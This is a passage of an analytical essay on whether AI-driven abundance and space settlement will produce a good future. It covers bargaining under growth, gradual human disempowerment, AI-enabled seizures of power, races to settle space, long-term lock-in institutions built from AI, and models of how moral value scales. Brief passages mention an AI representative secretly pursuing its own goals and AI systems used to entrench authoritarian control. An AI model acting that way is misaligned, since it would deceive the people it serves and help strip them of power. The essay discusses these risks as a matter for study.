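The engineer Eric Drexler makes a stronger claim, that plenty weakens the motive for conflict. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2024) compares dividing a fixed stock of resources, where one side can gain only what the other loses, with dividing a stock that is about to grow 1,000-fold. In the second case, half of the new total is so much more than either side has now that holding out for 90% hardly seems worth the risk of a war. Drexler calls the result "Paretotopian", after the Pareto improvement, economists' term for a change that makes someone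 better off and nobody worse off.

An example shows when this works. Suppose A and B each have 1 unit today, and the total is about to grow from 2 units to 2,000. If they share it equally, each gets 1,000. A could instead attack and seize 1,800, but there is a probability q that the war ruins the expansion and leaves both with the 1 unit they have now. If A's satisfaction is the logarithm of its resources, attacking pays only when

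(1 − q) ln 1,800 + q ln 1 > ln 1,000

which requires q to be below about 8%. The table gives the highest risk of ruin that A would accept at different scales of growth. In the last column, A values every unit equally, as someone might who wanted to create as many happy people, or paperclips, as possible.

| Growth in total resources | A's satisfaction is logarithmic | A values every unit equally |
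|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 20% | 47% |
| 1,000-fold | 8% | 44% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 4% | 44% |

Growth makes the logarithmic party more cautious, as Drexler expects, but only because it has more to lose if the war ruins everything. Without that risk, seizing 90% would be as tempting after growth as before, since ln 1,800 − ln 1,000 = ln 1.8 − ln 1. Drexler recognizes this problem and replies that people judge a single great leap from where they stand now, and that most would care far more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million. That is probably true of people today, but it may not be true of their descendants, who will have been rich all their lives and may want to double what they have.

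The party that values every unit equally barely responds to growth. It would still prefer a deal to a ruinous war, but on different terms. Suppose A has this attitude, B's satisfaction is logarithmic, and they are equally strong. A war has a 20% chance of ruining the expansion. Otherwise the winner gets 1,800 units and the loser 200. A values the war at about 800 units, so it will refuse any offer below 40% of the 2,000 units. B values the war the same as 167 units for certain, so it would settle for 8%. Both prefer any split that gives A between 40% and 92% to war, and A can push for the top of that range because B has more to fear from war.

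In this example, abundance keeps the peace by making B, the easily satisfied party, willing to give most of the resources away. B may not mind if all it wants is a comfortable life. If it also cares about what happens in the rest of the universe, it loses a great deal unless the two parties can find a trade that serves both sets of values. Even a deal that would suit both sides may fail if each expects to win a war or neither trusts the other to keep its word.

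### Status, power and security

Some goods stay scarce however much there is of everything else. If A cares about its share of the total, its satisfaction is

A's resources / (A's resources + B's resources)

and multiplying everything by 1,000 leaves the fraction unchanged. Keynes's relative needs were of this kind. Drexler argues that growth still helps, since a society can have very unequal wealth and a high standard of living for everyone. This is a fair answer for people who want a bigger house than their neighbour's.

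A world in which everybody is rich and free would not satisfy people who want power over others, and Drexler accepts that this desire "remains problematic". *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* argues that the desire has been common through most of history, and that a conqueror proves he has won by making the loser do something against his will.

Peaceful countries may also compete for relative power, because an army ten times larger gives no extra safety against a rival whose army has grown just as much. Drexler says that defence can be made secure even between very unequal neighbours, so that what one has need not threaten the other. His case depends heavily on this claim, but he leaves the argument for it to another occasion. If attack turns out to be easier than defence, each side has to worry about what the other will do with its new wealth, and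 faster growth increases that worry.

### Why firms and governments serve people

Sharing also depends on who controls the resources. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that states serve their citizens because they need labour, taxes and soldiers from them, and it extends this argument to the whole economy. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Firms therefore mostly pay people to make things that people want to buy.

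If AI does the work, companies and governments depend less on people. Wages shrink, so firms earn more by selling to whoever owns the AI, or to other firms that AI runs. A company that insists on human managers loses business to rivals that don't. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes AI harder to do without. Governments collect their revenue from AI companies, and use AI to replace the soldiers and police officers who might have refused to fire on a crowd. All of this can happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does what its owner asked.

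*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two possible results. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich or get richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. An optimistic forecast about human living standards could still come true under relative disempowerment. But most of the cosmic endowment would go to purposes that people hadn't chosen, so any forecast about the whole future would depend on what those purposes were.

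Recent economic research gives some reason to doubt that a fall in labour's share of output is bad for workers in itself. The average wage is output per worker multiplied by labour's share. If that share falls from 60% to 50% while output per worker doubles, wages rise by two-thirds. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrialised countries it covers, including the United States, Germany and Japan. If so, technology that lowered the share somewhat would raise wages.

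This finding doesn't extend to an economy that hardly needs workers. If labour's share fell to 1%, output per worker would have to rise 60-fold to keep wages where they were. In a simple model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything, so rising wages over the next few years would fit both accounts. Wages also measure what people can buy, and are weak evidence of whether a government has to listen to them.

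*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models how automation would affect the budgets of the 27 European Union countries. When public services expand to meet demand, automation raises output by 12%, but deficits grow because income moves from wages to capital, which governments tax more lightly. If foreign investors own all the new capital, much of the profit escapes these countries' taxes. The model leaves out job losses, which would increase the deficits, and changes in tax policy, which could reduce them.

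*Gradual Disempowerment* describes the risk of a state that lives on AI profits and no longer needs its citizens. To live on those profits, a state has to tax them. Many European governments might first face the opposite problem, in which they still depend on their citizens but can't afford to serve them as well as they do now. That would give them a strong reason to tax capital more heavily, and the more they succeeded, the more they would resemble oil states, which rely little on taxing their citizens.

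Another objection is that the process may never get that far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Mass unemployment could well lead to strikes, bans or a financial crisis that stopped this progress. The criticism is reasonable, but it does little to help an optimist who relies on the argument from abundance, because step 2 of that argument also needs AI progress to continue.

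### What might keep people in control

People could keep their income by owning the machines. If they held 1% of an economy that had grown 1,000-fold, their share would be worth ten times the entire old economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Beren Millidge's reply that England's landowners began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many of those landowners stayed rich for generations, which is what matters for a forecast about living standards. The more serious problem is that ownership depends on courts and police. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have suggested that people might become too weak to defend their property rights against AI systems.

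Redistribution would help people who own nothing, but it would make citizens depend on the state just as it stops needing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes this as shifting the burden, since people who have lost their bargaining power with employers must trust the government instead. Norway shows that a government can deserve that trust, at least if the country was a democracy before it found oil.

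*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and argues that legislatures must pass it before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. The paper overstates its case by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. But its point about timing is good, because a law that gives every citizen a share of AI profits is much easier to win while the government needs those citizens to work and fight.

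Voting might then protect the law, as it helps to protect pensions now. *Gradual Disempowerment* expects elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians rely on AI systems to advise them, draft the laws and explain what the existing laws mean. Voters would find it harder to tell whether anyone had carried out their wishes. But AI could also help them read a 2,000-page bill, so it could make this either harder or easier overall.

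In principle, the most promising reply is that people can stay in charge without doing the work themselves. In *Video and transcript of talk on “Can goodness compete?”*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives the example of parents who hire a security guard to protect their children, so that the guard's labour serves the parents' values. He describes a future in which everyone has an AI representative that earns money, bargains and fights on their behalf. He thinks human labour will almost certainly be uncompetitive in the long run, but that human values could still compete. This depends on alignment, because a representative that secretly pursued its own goals would be worse than none.

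*Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* expresses the hope that a world with many strong players, whose systems and interests overlap, can form stable coalitions of humans and AI systems in which everyone gains. It acknowledges that the plan may be of little help if AI advances very suddenly. Having many competing players also doesn't protect people by itself, just as fierce competition among poultry companies hasn't helped chickens. Competition among AI systems would help people only if enough of the systems worked for them, or if people still had something to offer the systems that didn't.

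### Seizing power and claiming space

AI could also help someone take control on purpose. Until now, even a dictator has needed thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials to obey him, and any of them might refuse or join a coup. Replacing these people with obedient machines would remove that check. The machines could also watch the population closely enough to stop a revolt before it started. Tom Davidson of Forethought warned in an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that such systems could threaten democracy. This is a reason for optimists to worry even if most people are kind. The combined wishes of millions of people are usually more moderate than those of one random person, and someone who seizes power is likely to be less kind than most.

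A country could become dominant by using resources in space, without attacking other countries or taking anything from them. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could outgrow all the others. *How to make the future better* argues that early claims in the solar system could turn a temporary technical lead into a permanent advantage.

The size of the advantage depends on how fast the settlers' industry grows. Suppose two countries expand at the same rate in space, one starts five years earlier, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. At 2.3% growth a year, the leader ends up with 53% of the resources. At 30%, it gets 79%. If industry doubles every year, as Binder thinks possible, the leader gets 97%. The later country could get more by copying the leader's technology, or less if the leader blocked its launches. Forethought's podcast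 on the subject lists other benefits of going first, including the best orbits, more practice, and factories already in space that don't need materials from Earth.

This outcome of the race is far from certain. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson (2025) leaves open whether a country with 60% of world GDP could take more than 90% of the solar system. He concludes that if it couldn't, space might preserve a country's dominance but wouldn't create it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* similarly questions whether anything specific to space adds to a lead already held on Earth.

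International law has few rules on who may own or use resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory on other planets and moons, but governments disagree about whether companies may own what they mine there. The United States passed a law in 2015 that allows its companies to do so. No agreement sets how much of the Sun's light one country may collect.

The argument from plenty could work well here if people acted on it early. Suppose two equally matched countries have logarithmic preferences and neither knows which will lead. An even gamble between 97% and 3% of the solar system is only as good to each of them as a guaranteed 17%, so both should prefer an agreement to split it equally. Once one country is five years ahead, it has much less reason to sign.

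### How competition could use up the surplus

Even a fair division of resources may not last. The economist Thomas Malthus argued that populations tend to grow until there is barely enough to live on. *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* points out that nearly all wild animals, and most humans in history, have lived that way, which would make the comfort of the past two centuries an exception.

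A civilisation that had been expanding through space for 1,000 years could reach at most eight times as much matter after another 1,000, because the volume within its reach grows with the cube of time. The table shows what would happen over that second millennium if its wealth grew in proportion.

| Population growth per year | Population after 1,000 years | Total wealth | Wealth per head |
|---|---|---|---|
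| 0% | unchanged | 8 times | 8 times |
| 0.2% | 7.4 times | 8 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.5% | 147 times | 8 times | 5% of its starting level |
| 1% | 21,000 times | 8 times | 0.04% of its starting level |

Suppose that at the start everyone had a million times as much as people have today. With 1% annual population growth, they would have about 380 times what people have today after that millennium. After another millennium, they would have only 6% of what people have today, although the civilisation's total wealth would have grown 27-fold since the start. The population would probably stop growing before then, either by choice or because people could no longer feed their children.

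A small group that keeps growing could eventually outnumber everyone else, even though rich people have fewer children and the birth rate in most rich countries is now too low to keep the population steady without immigration. If one person in a million belongs to a group that grows by 1% a year and the rest of the population stays constant, that group becomes the majority in about 1,400 years. This requires the group's descendants to keep having large families, and human children often don't live as their parents did.

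Digital minds would remove much of that protection. A copy has the same wishes as the original, including any wish to make more copies, and it doesn't have to grow up first. If one digital mind in a million wanted to multiply and could double its numbers every year, its copies would outnumber all the others in 20 years. A law against unlimited copying could prevent this if every place with enough computers enforced it.

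Selection may also change what minds are like. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers whether play, art and even consciousness might disappear if minds without them could do the same work with fewer resources. He later described a civilisation that keeps growing after it has lost consciousness as a "Disneyland with no children". Nobody knows whether an efficient mind could do without consciousness or whether any mind able to understand itself would be conscious.

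### Races to the frontier

Settlers may compete to reach new stars first. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagines colonies that grow around a star and then launch "seeds" towards others. If nobody can enforce property rights over unsettled stars, whoever arrives first gets them. Colonists who pause to enjoy what they have, or who save some of it for later, fall behind the frontier. After many generations, the colonies at the frontier all descend from those that expanded as fast as they could sustain, whatever their founders wanted. In an earlier essay, *The Great Filter*, Hanson writes that colonists may also take greater and greater risks to be first.

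How much a more aggressive settlement strategy gains depends on the number of generations. Suppose one strategy leaves 1% more descendants per generation than another. Settlers who cross the Milky Way in hops of 100 light years need about 1,000 generations, and by the end the more aggressive lineage outnumbers the other by about 21,000 to one. If they launch probes directly to their final destinations, there is one generation and the difference is 1%. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's model with long-range settlement in this way, and notes that long-range settlement uses fewer resources and leaves less time for evolution. But it adds that long-range settlement isn't the fastest kind, and that competition might push settlers towards other strategies.

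Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of competition that people often confuse. In one, everyone ends up worse off than necessary, as when two countries build huge arsenals to match each other. All of them would prefer to stop, so a reliable agreement solves the problem. He is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier.

The other kind involves rivals who don't want to stop. Carlsmith calls them "locusts": agents that value growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser both want to save raw material for what they will eventually build, happy lives in one case and paperclips in the other, so they can use the same strategy until then. Locusts might burn an entire galaxy to travel 1% faster, which nobody who wanted to use that galaxy would do. Near the speed of light, that 1% could be decisive, because they would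 reach a galaxy a billion light years away about ten million years before their rivals. They would have no reason to accept a treaty, because they already have what they want.

Carlsmith also mentions more ordinary handicaps of this type, such as refusing to lie or exploit others, having a fragile human body to protect, and spending time checking that one's values haven't changed. People with these handicaps could lose to competitors without them. But decent people also have advantages, since others trust them and they waste less effort fighting among themselves. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger over millions of years. Liberal countries have done well for a century or so, but Carlsmith points out that this is a small sample of possible political systems.

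If settlers can easily defend a star, slower civilisations keep what they already have and lose only the unsettled stars. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that leaving locusts entirely alone would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%, but agreed that stopping them would be necessary if defence was difficult. Carlsmith is wary of people who feel sure that defence in space will be easy.

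### Institutions strong enough to stop it

Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how well our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Some authority would have to enforce property rights across enormous distances to prevent a race between the stars. It would also have to limit copying to prevent Malthusian growth. To prevent locusts from spreading, it might have to forbid people to create certain kinds of mind. A single group that escaped could grow until the rules no longer mattered, so the authority would need to last as long as the threat did.

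Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could make such an authority possible. They assume *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim an institution built from AGI systems could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

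The institution would begin by storing its values, perhaps in a digital mind that understood them and could judge new cases. Computers can protect such a record by keeping several copies and using the version that most of them share. If each copy has a 1% chance of an error in a given place and the errors are independent, a majority vote of 11 copies is wrong there about once in two billion times. With copies on different continents or planets, the record would survive a local disaster.

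Even with a perfect record, the AI systems that act on it could change their values. To guard against this, the institution could consult a freshly restored copy of a system before any important decision, and have AI systems with different experiences check one another. In the extreme, it could forbid philosophy that might lead its members to new values. Finnveden and his co-authors consider this the least certain part of the argument, because an AI's values may be mixed up with everything else it learns, as ours seem to be.

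The institution would also have to defeat its enemies. Empires have fallen because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technology favoured different values, or soldiers rebelled. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. A world government made of loyal AI systems would have no ageing leaders, no human soldiers and no foreign enemies on Earth, so the main outside threat would be extraterrestrials.

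The case for long-term stability is strongest for an institution that stays on Earth and stops developing, since it would meet few surprises. Settling space requires more technology and involves more unforeseeable events. *AGI and Lock-in* still concludes that, leaving aliens aside, a civilisation that stays stable for a trillion years is probably feasible. Its analysis is more careful than earlier discussions. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky called his own case for lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it.

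Such an institution may never be built, but the chance that someone builds one grows with time. If a society has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, the chance that it does so is 63% within 1,000 years and more than 99.99% within 10,000. Abundance may raise the annual chance, because a very rich government could afford to guard itself without making its citizens poorer. The government could also start with modest protections and strengthen them over centuries, so there might never be a moment when anyone clearly chose lock-in.

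Optimists therefore have to worry that competition may consume the surplus if institutions are weak, and that strong institutions may make a mistake last almost forever. A government powerful enough to stop groups from consuming resources as fast as possible could also suppress dissidents. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need substantial limits on competition, and he finds that prospect frightening.

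A compromise would be to make only a few rules permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests an institution that resists all change except from sources its founders endorsed, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The rules might protect basic rights and divide the stars, and leave everything else open. That would be much safer than fixing one generation's whole morality. Someone would still have to choose who could vote, whether digital minds counted, and how many votes a mind with a million copies would have.

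They would have to decide much of this before the settlers left. If independent groups set out in different directions without common rules, coordinating them may become permanently impossible, which Finnveden and his co-authors also count as a form of lock-in. Settlers who went too far to send a message home would need to take the enforcer with them, including any mistakes its designers had built into it.

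## The value of a rich future, including its suffering

Suppose the first four steps of the argument from abundance all succeed, so that civilisation collects the Sun's energy, wealth improves people's lives, and institutions share it and keep the peace. Whether the future has then gone well depends on what counts as a good future. If nearly every rich and peaceful future is about as good as the best one, abundance is almost enough, and the aims in step 5 hardly matter. If few come close, most of the value the resources could provide depends on what people do with them. Some rich futures might even be worse than no future at all.

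### How to score a future

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill score futures on a scale where human extinction with no worthwhile successor is 0 and a *best feasible future* is 1. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A *mostly-great future* scores at least 0.5, and a *eutopia* at least 0.9.

The scores between 0 and 1 come from gambles. A future scores 0.3 if getting it for certain is as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. So anyone who thinks a future falls short of mostly-great must also think that a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction would be better than that future.

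Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a world they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all of them very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. This is roughly the future Musk promises, with better treatment of animals. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the value of such a world could easily be far below 0.5, though most people would surely refuse to risk it on a coin toss.

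### What a pleasant world could be missing

One possible flaw in common-sense utopia is its size. A galaxy full of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable than a single solar system of them. If so, common-sense utopia scores close to 0. Its inhabitants might never notice this flaw, because a larger population wouldn't make any of them better off.

The right size also depends on *population ethics*, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. Suppose the same resources could support either 10 billion people with a well-being of 100 each or a trillion people with a well-being of 2 each. On the *total view*, the value of a population is the sum of its members' well-being, so the smaller population is worth 1 trillion and the larger one 2 trillion. On a *critical-level view*, the value a life adds is its well-being minus some positive level. If that level is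 5, the smaller population is worth 950 billion and the larger one minus 3 trillion, which is worse than extinction.

Digital minds raise similar problems. If the law treats them as software that people can own, they may be much worse off than they could have been, even if they never suffer. If switching one off counts as a death, there could be an enormous number of deaths. Giving digital minds full rights isn't clearly safe either. They could multiply until they outvoted everyone else, and anyone who thinks human values are special might see that as the loss of nearly everything worthwhile.

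People also disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. Others think that a life goes well when people get what they want, or that knowledge, friendship and beauty are good for people in their own right. This disagreement mostly makes little practical difference today, because health, money and education help people on all of these views. A civilisation that could design minds would have to choose between them. It might fill the galaxy with permanently blissful machines that have no friends, knowledge or freedom. A hedonist could think this close to perfect, while someone who values friendship and knowledge could think it almost worthless.

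Moorhouse and MacAskill list many more possible mistakes. A society might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs. It might also fill space with nearly identical lives when variety matters.

These examples show that moral theories disagree, but they don't prove that the correct one is demanding. Someone who is sure that happy, free people are all that matters can dismiss most of these examples as other people's errors. But people this sure of their moral views have often been wrong. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty, and often even the victims didn't see that this was wrong.

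### A product of five factors

To show how one flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future, Moorhouse and MacAskill use a simple model. The value of the future is the product of several factors, which might stand for happiness, freedom, diversity and so on. With five of them,

V = x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ × x₅

where each factor is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, so the mean value is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. The median is about 0.009. A future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48.

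At the 99.99th percentile, which Moorhouse and MacAskill define as a best feasible future, the product is 0.64. A mostly-great future needs at least half of that, and only about 0.6% of futures reach it. A single bad factor is enough to prevent a mostly-great future. If four factors are at 0.95 and the fifth is at 0.01, the product is 0.008, although the average factor is 0.76. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person who has good friends, plenty of money and an excellent job but suffers from severe depression.

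The result depends on the assumptions, as the table shows. The last column gives the chance that a future has at least half the value of the best feasible one.

| Assumption about the five factors | Mean value | Best feasible | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, from 0 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Perfectly correlated, from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Independent, from 0.8 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.92 | about 95% |
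| Independent, from 0 to 1, but averaged instead of multiplied | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62% |

Nearly all futures are mostly-great if every factor is likely to be high and there are only a few factors, but nobody knows how many there are. Five factors at 0.9 multiply to 0.59, ten to 0.35, and thirty to 0.04.

The factors seem likely to be somewhat correlated. A society that thinks carefully enough to treat digital minds well will probably also think carefully about population ethics, and one that a tyrant controls may get both wrong. Correlation makes mostly-great futures much more common, though still far from the norm. But the result depends most on the assumption that the factors multiply. If more of one good can make up for a shortage of another, most futures turn out fairly well even when the factors are independent. The model illustrates what follows if value works like a product, but it can't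 show that this assumption is true.

### How value grows with resources

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask which moral views could make a mostly-great future easy to reach. They start with *linear* views, which hold that twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. On such a view, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way but went no further would have only about one 20-billionth of the value of the best achievable future, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

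A civilisation must also use its resources well. If it controls 80% of the resources it could have reached and gets 60% of the possible value from each unit, it achieves 48% of the possible value and narrowly misses being mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that a few uses of resources are far better than all the rest, in which case even 60% would be very hard to achieve. They cite Dostoevsky, who wrote that one might give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy. They also cite a survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. This is weak evidence about what future minds could feel, but it suggests that the range is wide.

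Linear views can seem fanatical. They imply that a 0.001% chance of a eutopia, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in one solar system. To avoid this, a person might hold that value has an upper bound. Let x be the amount of good in the future, measured in common-sense utopias, and let

V = x / (1 + x)

One common-sense utopia then scores 0.5, nine score 0.9, and no number of them scores more than 1. A mostly-great future is therefore easy to reach, and the other 20 billion galaxies add little value.

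A mostly-great future is easy to reach, though, only if the bound applies to the difference that humanity makes. If it applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution may be a tiny addition to a very large total. Suppose that alien civilisations have already produced a million units of good. Under the same formula, adding 100 more units is worth almost exactly 100 times as much as adding one, so the bounded view behaves like a linear view for any choice that humans face.

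Even then, the result depends on how one combines goods and bads. *Joint* aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the formula to what remains. *Separate* aggregation applies the formula to each first, then subtracts the result for the bads from the result for the goods.

| Future | Joint aggregation | Separate aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 9/10 = 0.90 | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 |
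| 5 units of good, none of bad | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

When goods and bads are aggregated separately, a little suffering can greatly reduce a future's value. Suppose a civilisation flourishes around all of the roughly 10²² stars within reach except one, where everything is as bad as common-sense utopia is good. The good is worth almost 1 and can't rise any further, but the misery around that one star subtracts 0.5, so the civilisation as a whole falls just short of mostly-great.

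Joint aggregation avoids this, but it has an odd result of its own. A future with a million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of equally intense misery scores 0, the same as extinction, because the two cancel out. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one more star raises the score to 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible that such a small change could matter so much. They conclude that most plausible views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best.

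Their argument works by elimination, so it is only as strong as the case against the views they reject. A person who finds the coin toss with extinction more absurd than the two million galaxies could reasonably keep joint aggregation, but should worry about terrible futures. If goodness has an upper bound and badness doesn't, the worst feasible future might score −10,000. A chance of about one in 10,000 of that future would make extinction preferable, even if every other outcome were the best feasible future.

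The choice of view can affect which policies look best. Suppose a cautious plan offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan offers a 70% chance of a eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. The table uses illustrative scores from Moorhouse and MacAskill, with a eutopia scored as 1 and the dystopia assumed to be the worst feasible future.

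| Moral view | Utopia | Dystopia | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Bounded above only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

Someone who is unsure which view is right can't simply average the rows, because setting the best feasible future at 1 on every view assumes that the same amount is at stake on each. Around the 1920s, astronomers discovered that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. On a linear view, that discovery cuts a settled solar system to a billionth of its former value relative to the best feasible future. A person who averaged in this way would have had to cut the linear view's weight in decisions about the solar system to a billionth of what it was. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this absurd. They think the more plausible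 methods of comparison give the linear view more influence over choices between good futures.

### Wonderful, but far below the best

None of this refutes an optimistic forecast, because the future can be good without being nearly as good as possible. Moorhouse makes a similar point in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. Even in a future with only a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value, the joy, freedom and discovery would be real, and could far exceed all the good that humanity has enjoyed so far.

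A reader in the same discussion questions whether people should aim for the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching it to sailing to a small island. The reader instead compares society to a ship already moving through better and worse waters. If the ship will probably miss the island, the crew might do better to improve the ship and look for a region that is very good and easy to stay in. This seems wise when the two goals conflict, but some actions, such as keeping options open and treating digital minds well, would serve both.

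The reply does weaken the argument from abundance in one way. If a future in one solar system is good enough, the billions of other galaxies add little to the case for optimism. They add a great deal only if value grows with scale, in which case a happy solar system is a tiny part of what was possible. So an optimist can't both use the size of the cosmic endowment to show how much is at stake and treat almost any pleasant outcome as close to the best.

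### Futures worse than none

Every factor in the product model is positive, so the worst possible score is just above 0. Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep their argument focused, and that they don't consider such futures very unlikely.

Letting the well-being factor run from −1 to 1, with the other four unchanged, brings back futures worse than extinction. They then make up half of all futures, and the mean falls from 1/32 to 0. If the well-being factor runs from −0.2 to 1, a sixth of futures are worse than extinction and the mean is 0.025. Negative well-being also changes how the other factors affect the result. If one of them stands for the size of civilisation, a higher score makes a miserable future worse.

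The sign of that one factor therefore matters more than anything else in the model. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, sets out arguments on both sides. Many of them come in pairs:

| Subject | Reason for hope | Reason for fear |
|---|---|---|
| History | Violence, disease, oppression and poverty have declined | Humans have done enormous harm to one another and to animals |
| Intentions | People gain more control over the world and mostly want good things | People also want power, status and revenge |
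| Evolution | It can favour altruism, especially towards descendants | It may produce more suffering than happiness, as perhaps in wild animals |
| Self-protection | Beings that can suffer may be able to defend their interests | Many may have no power to do so |
| Relations between groups | Cooperation benefits those who take part | A group can threaten to torture minds that its rivals care about |

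Some of the evidence supports both optimism and pessimism. An optimist can point out that hardly anyone wants farmed animals to suffer, and a pessimist can point out that people know about the suffering and let it continue. Both are right, so the example does little to settle whether stronger technology will bring more good than harm.

The row on self-protection is probably the most important for a rich future. If most future minds are digital workers that, like chickens, cannot protest or leave, the improvement in human lives over the past two centuries is little evidence of how their lives will go.

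Anthis gave each argument a score and added up the scores in several ways, using his own estimates and other people's. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%. These figures show how often the different ways of adding up the scores gave each result, not how likely the future is to be bad. Anthis puts more weight on improving the future than on making it larger, and he advises readers to be very skeptical of all such estimates.

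### The case for a positive expected value

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) reach a more hopeful conclusion. They first imagine the present world, with its humans, farmed animals and wild animals, spreading into space. Whether this would be good depends on how much moral weight each animal has. In their model, the total value is positive if that weight is proportional to the animal's number of neurons, and negative if it is proportional to the square root of that number.

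Suppose that a human has 100 billion neurons and an insect has 100,000. A million insects then count as much as one human if we weight lives by number of neurons, but only a thousand are needed if we weight by the square root of that number. Neither formula has much evidence behind it, yet insects outnumber humans by at least 100 million to one, so if their lives are mostly bad, the choice between the formulas can easily decide whether a living planet is a good thing.

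The main argument for optimism doesn't depend on today's animals. Future people or machines will have powerful tools, so the outcome will depend on what they want. Their aims could be *parallel* to ours, meaning they value what we would value after careful thought; *orthogonal*, meaning they care about things we regard as neutral, such as paperclips; or *anti-parallel*, meaning they want exactly what we think is bad. Very few of the countless possible aims are the precise opposite of ours, so deliberate effort should produce more good than harm on average.

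Powerful agents might also cause suffering as a side effect, by creating huge numbers of minds as tools for work, research or entertainment without caring how those minds feel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the happiness of minds built to be as happy as possible could still outweigh this suffering, because each of them would feel far more happiness than a mind used as a tool would feel suffering.

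Whether that works depends on the amounts. Say that a unit of resources produces 1,000 units of happiness in a mind built for happiness, and one unit of suffering in a mind built for work. If 1% of resources go to the happy minds and the rest to the workers, the total is

0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1 = +9.01

If only 0.01% go to the happy minds, the total is about −0.9. The break-even point is about 0.1%, so in this example a small amount of kindness is enough, but some is necessary. A small amount of cruelty would have as large an effect if someone built minds to suffer as much as possible.

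Brauner and Grosse-Holz put little weight on humanity's option to survive, learn more, and decide later whether to settle space. They argue that people wise enough to forgo settlement for moral reasons would probably have settled space well, and that cruel or indifferent rulers would go ahead anyway. On a scale where they are 90% confident that the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9, they estimate that the option to decide later adds only 0.07.

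They conclude that settling space has a positive expected value on most moral views that judge outcomes by well-being, though not on the overwhelming majority of them. The expected value is negative on views that give much more weight to suffering than to happiness.

### Whether happiness can make up for suffering

Optimism about a future that contains suffering assumes that happiness can compensate for it, which some people deny. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius described an implication of the total view that he called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The total view ranks a world in which everyone is extremely happy below one with a vast number of people in constant agony, if the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living.

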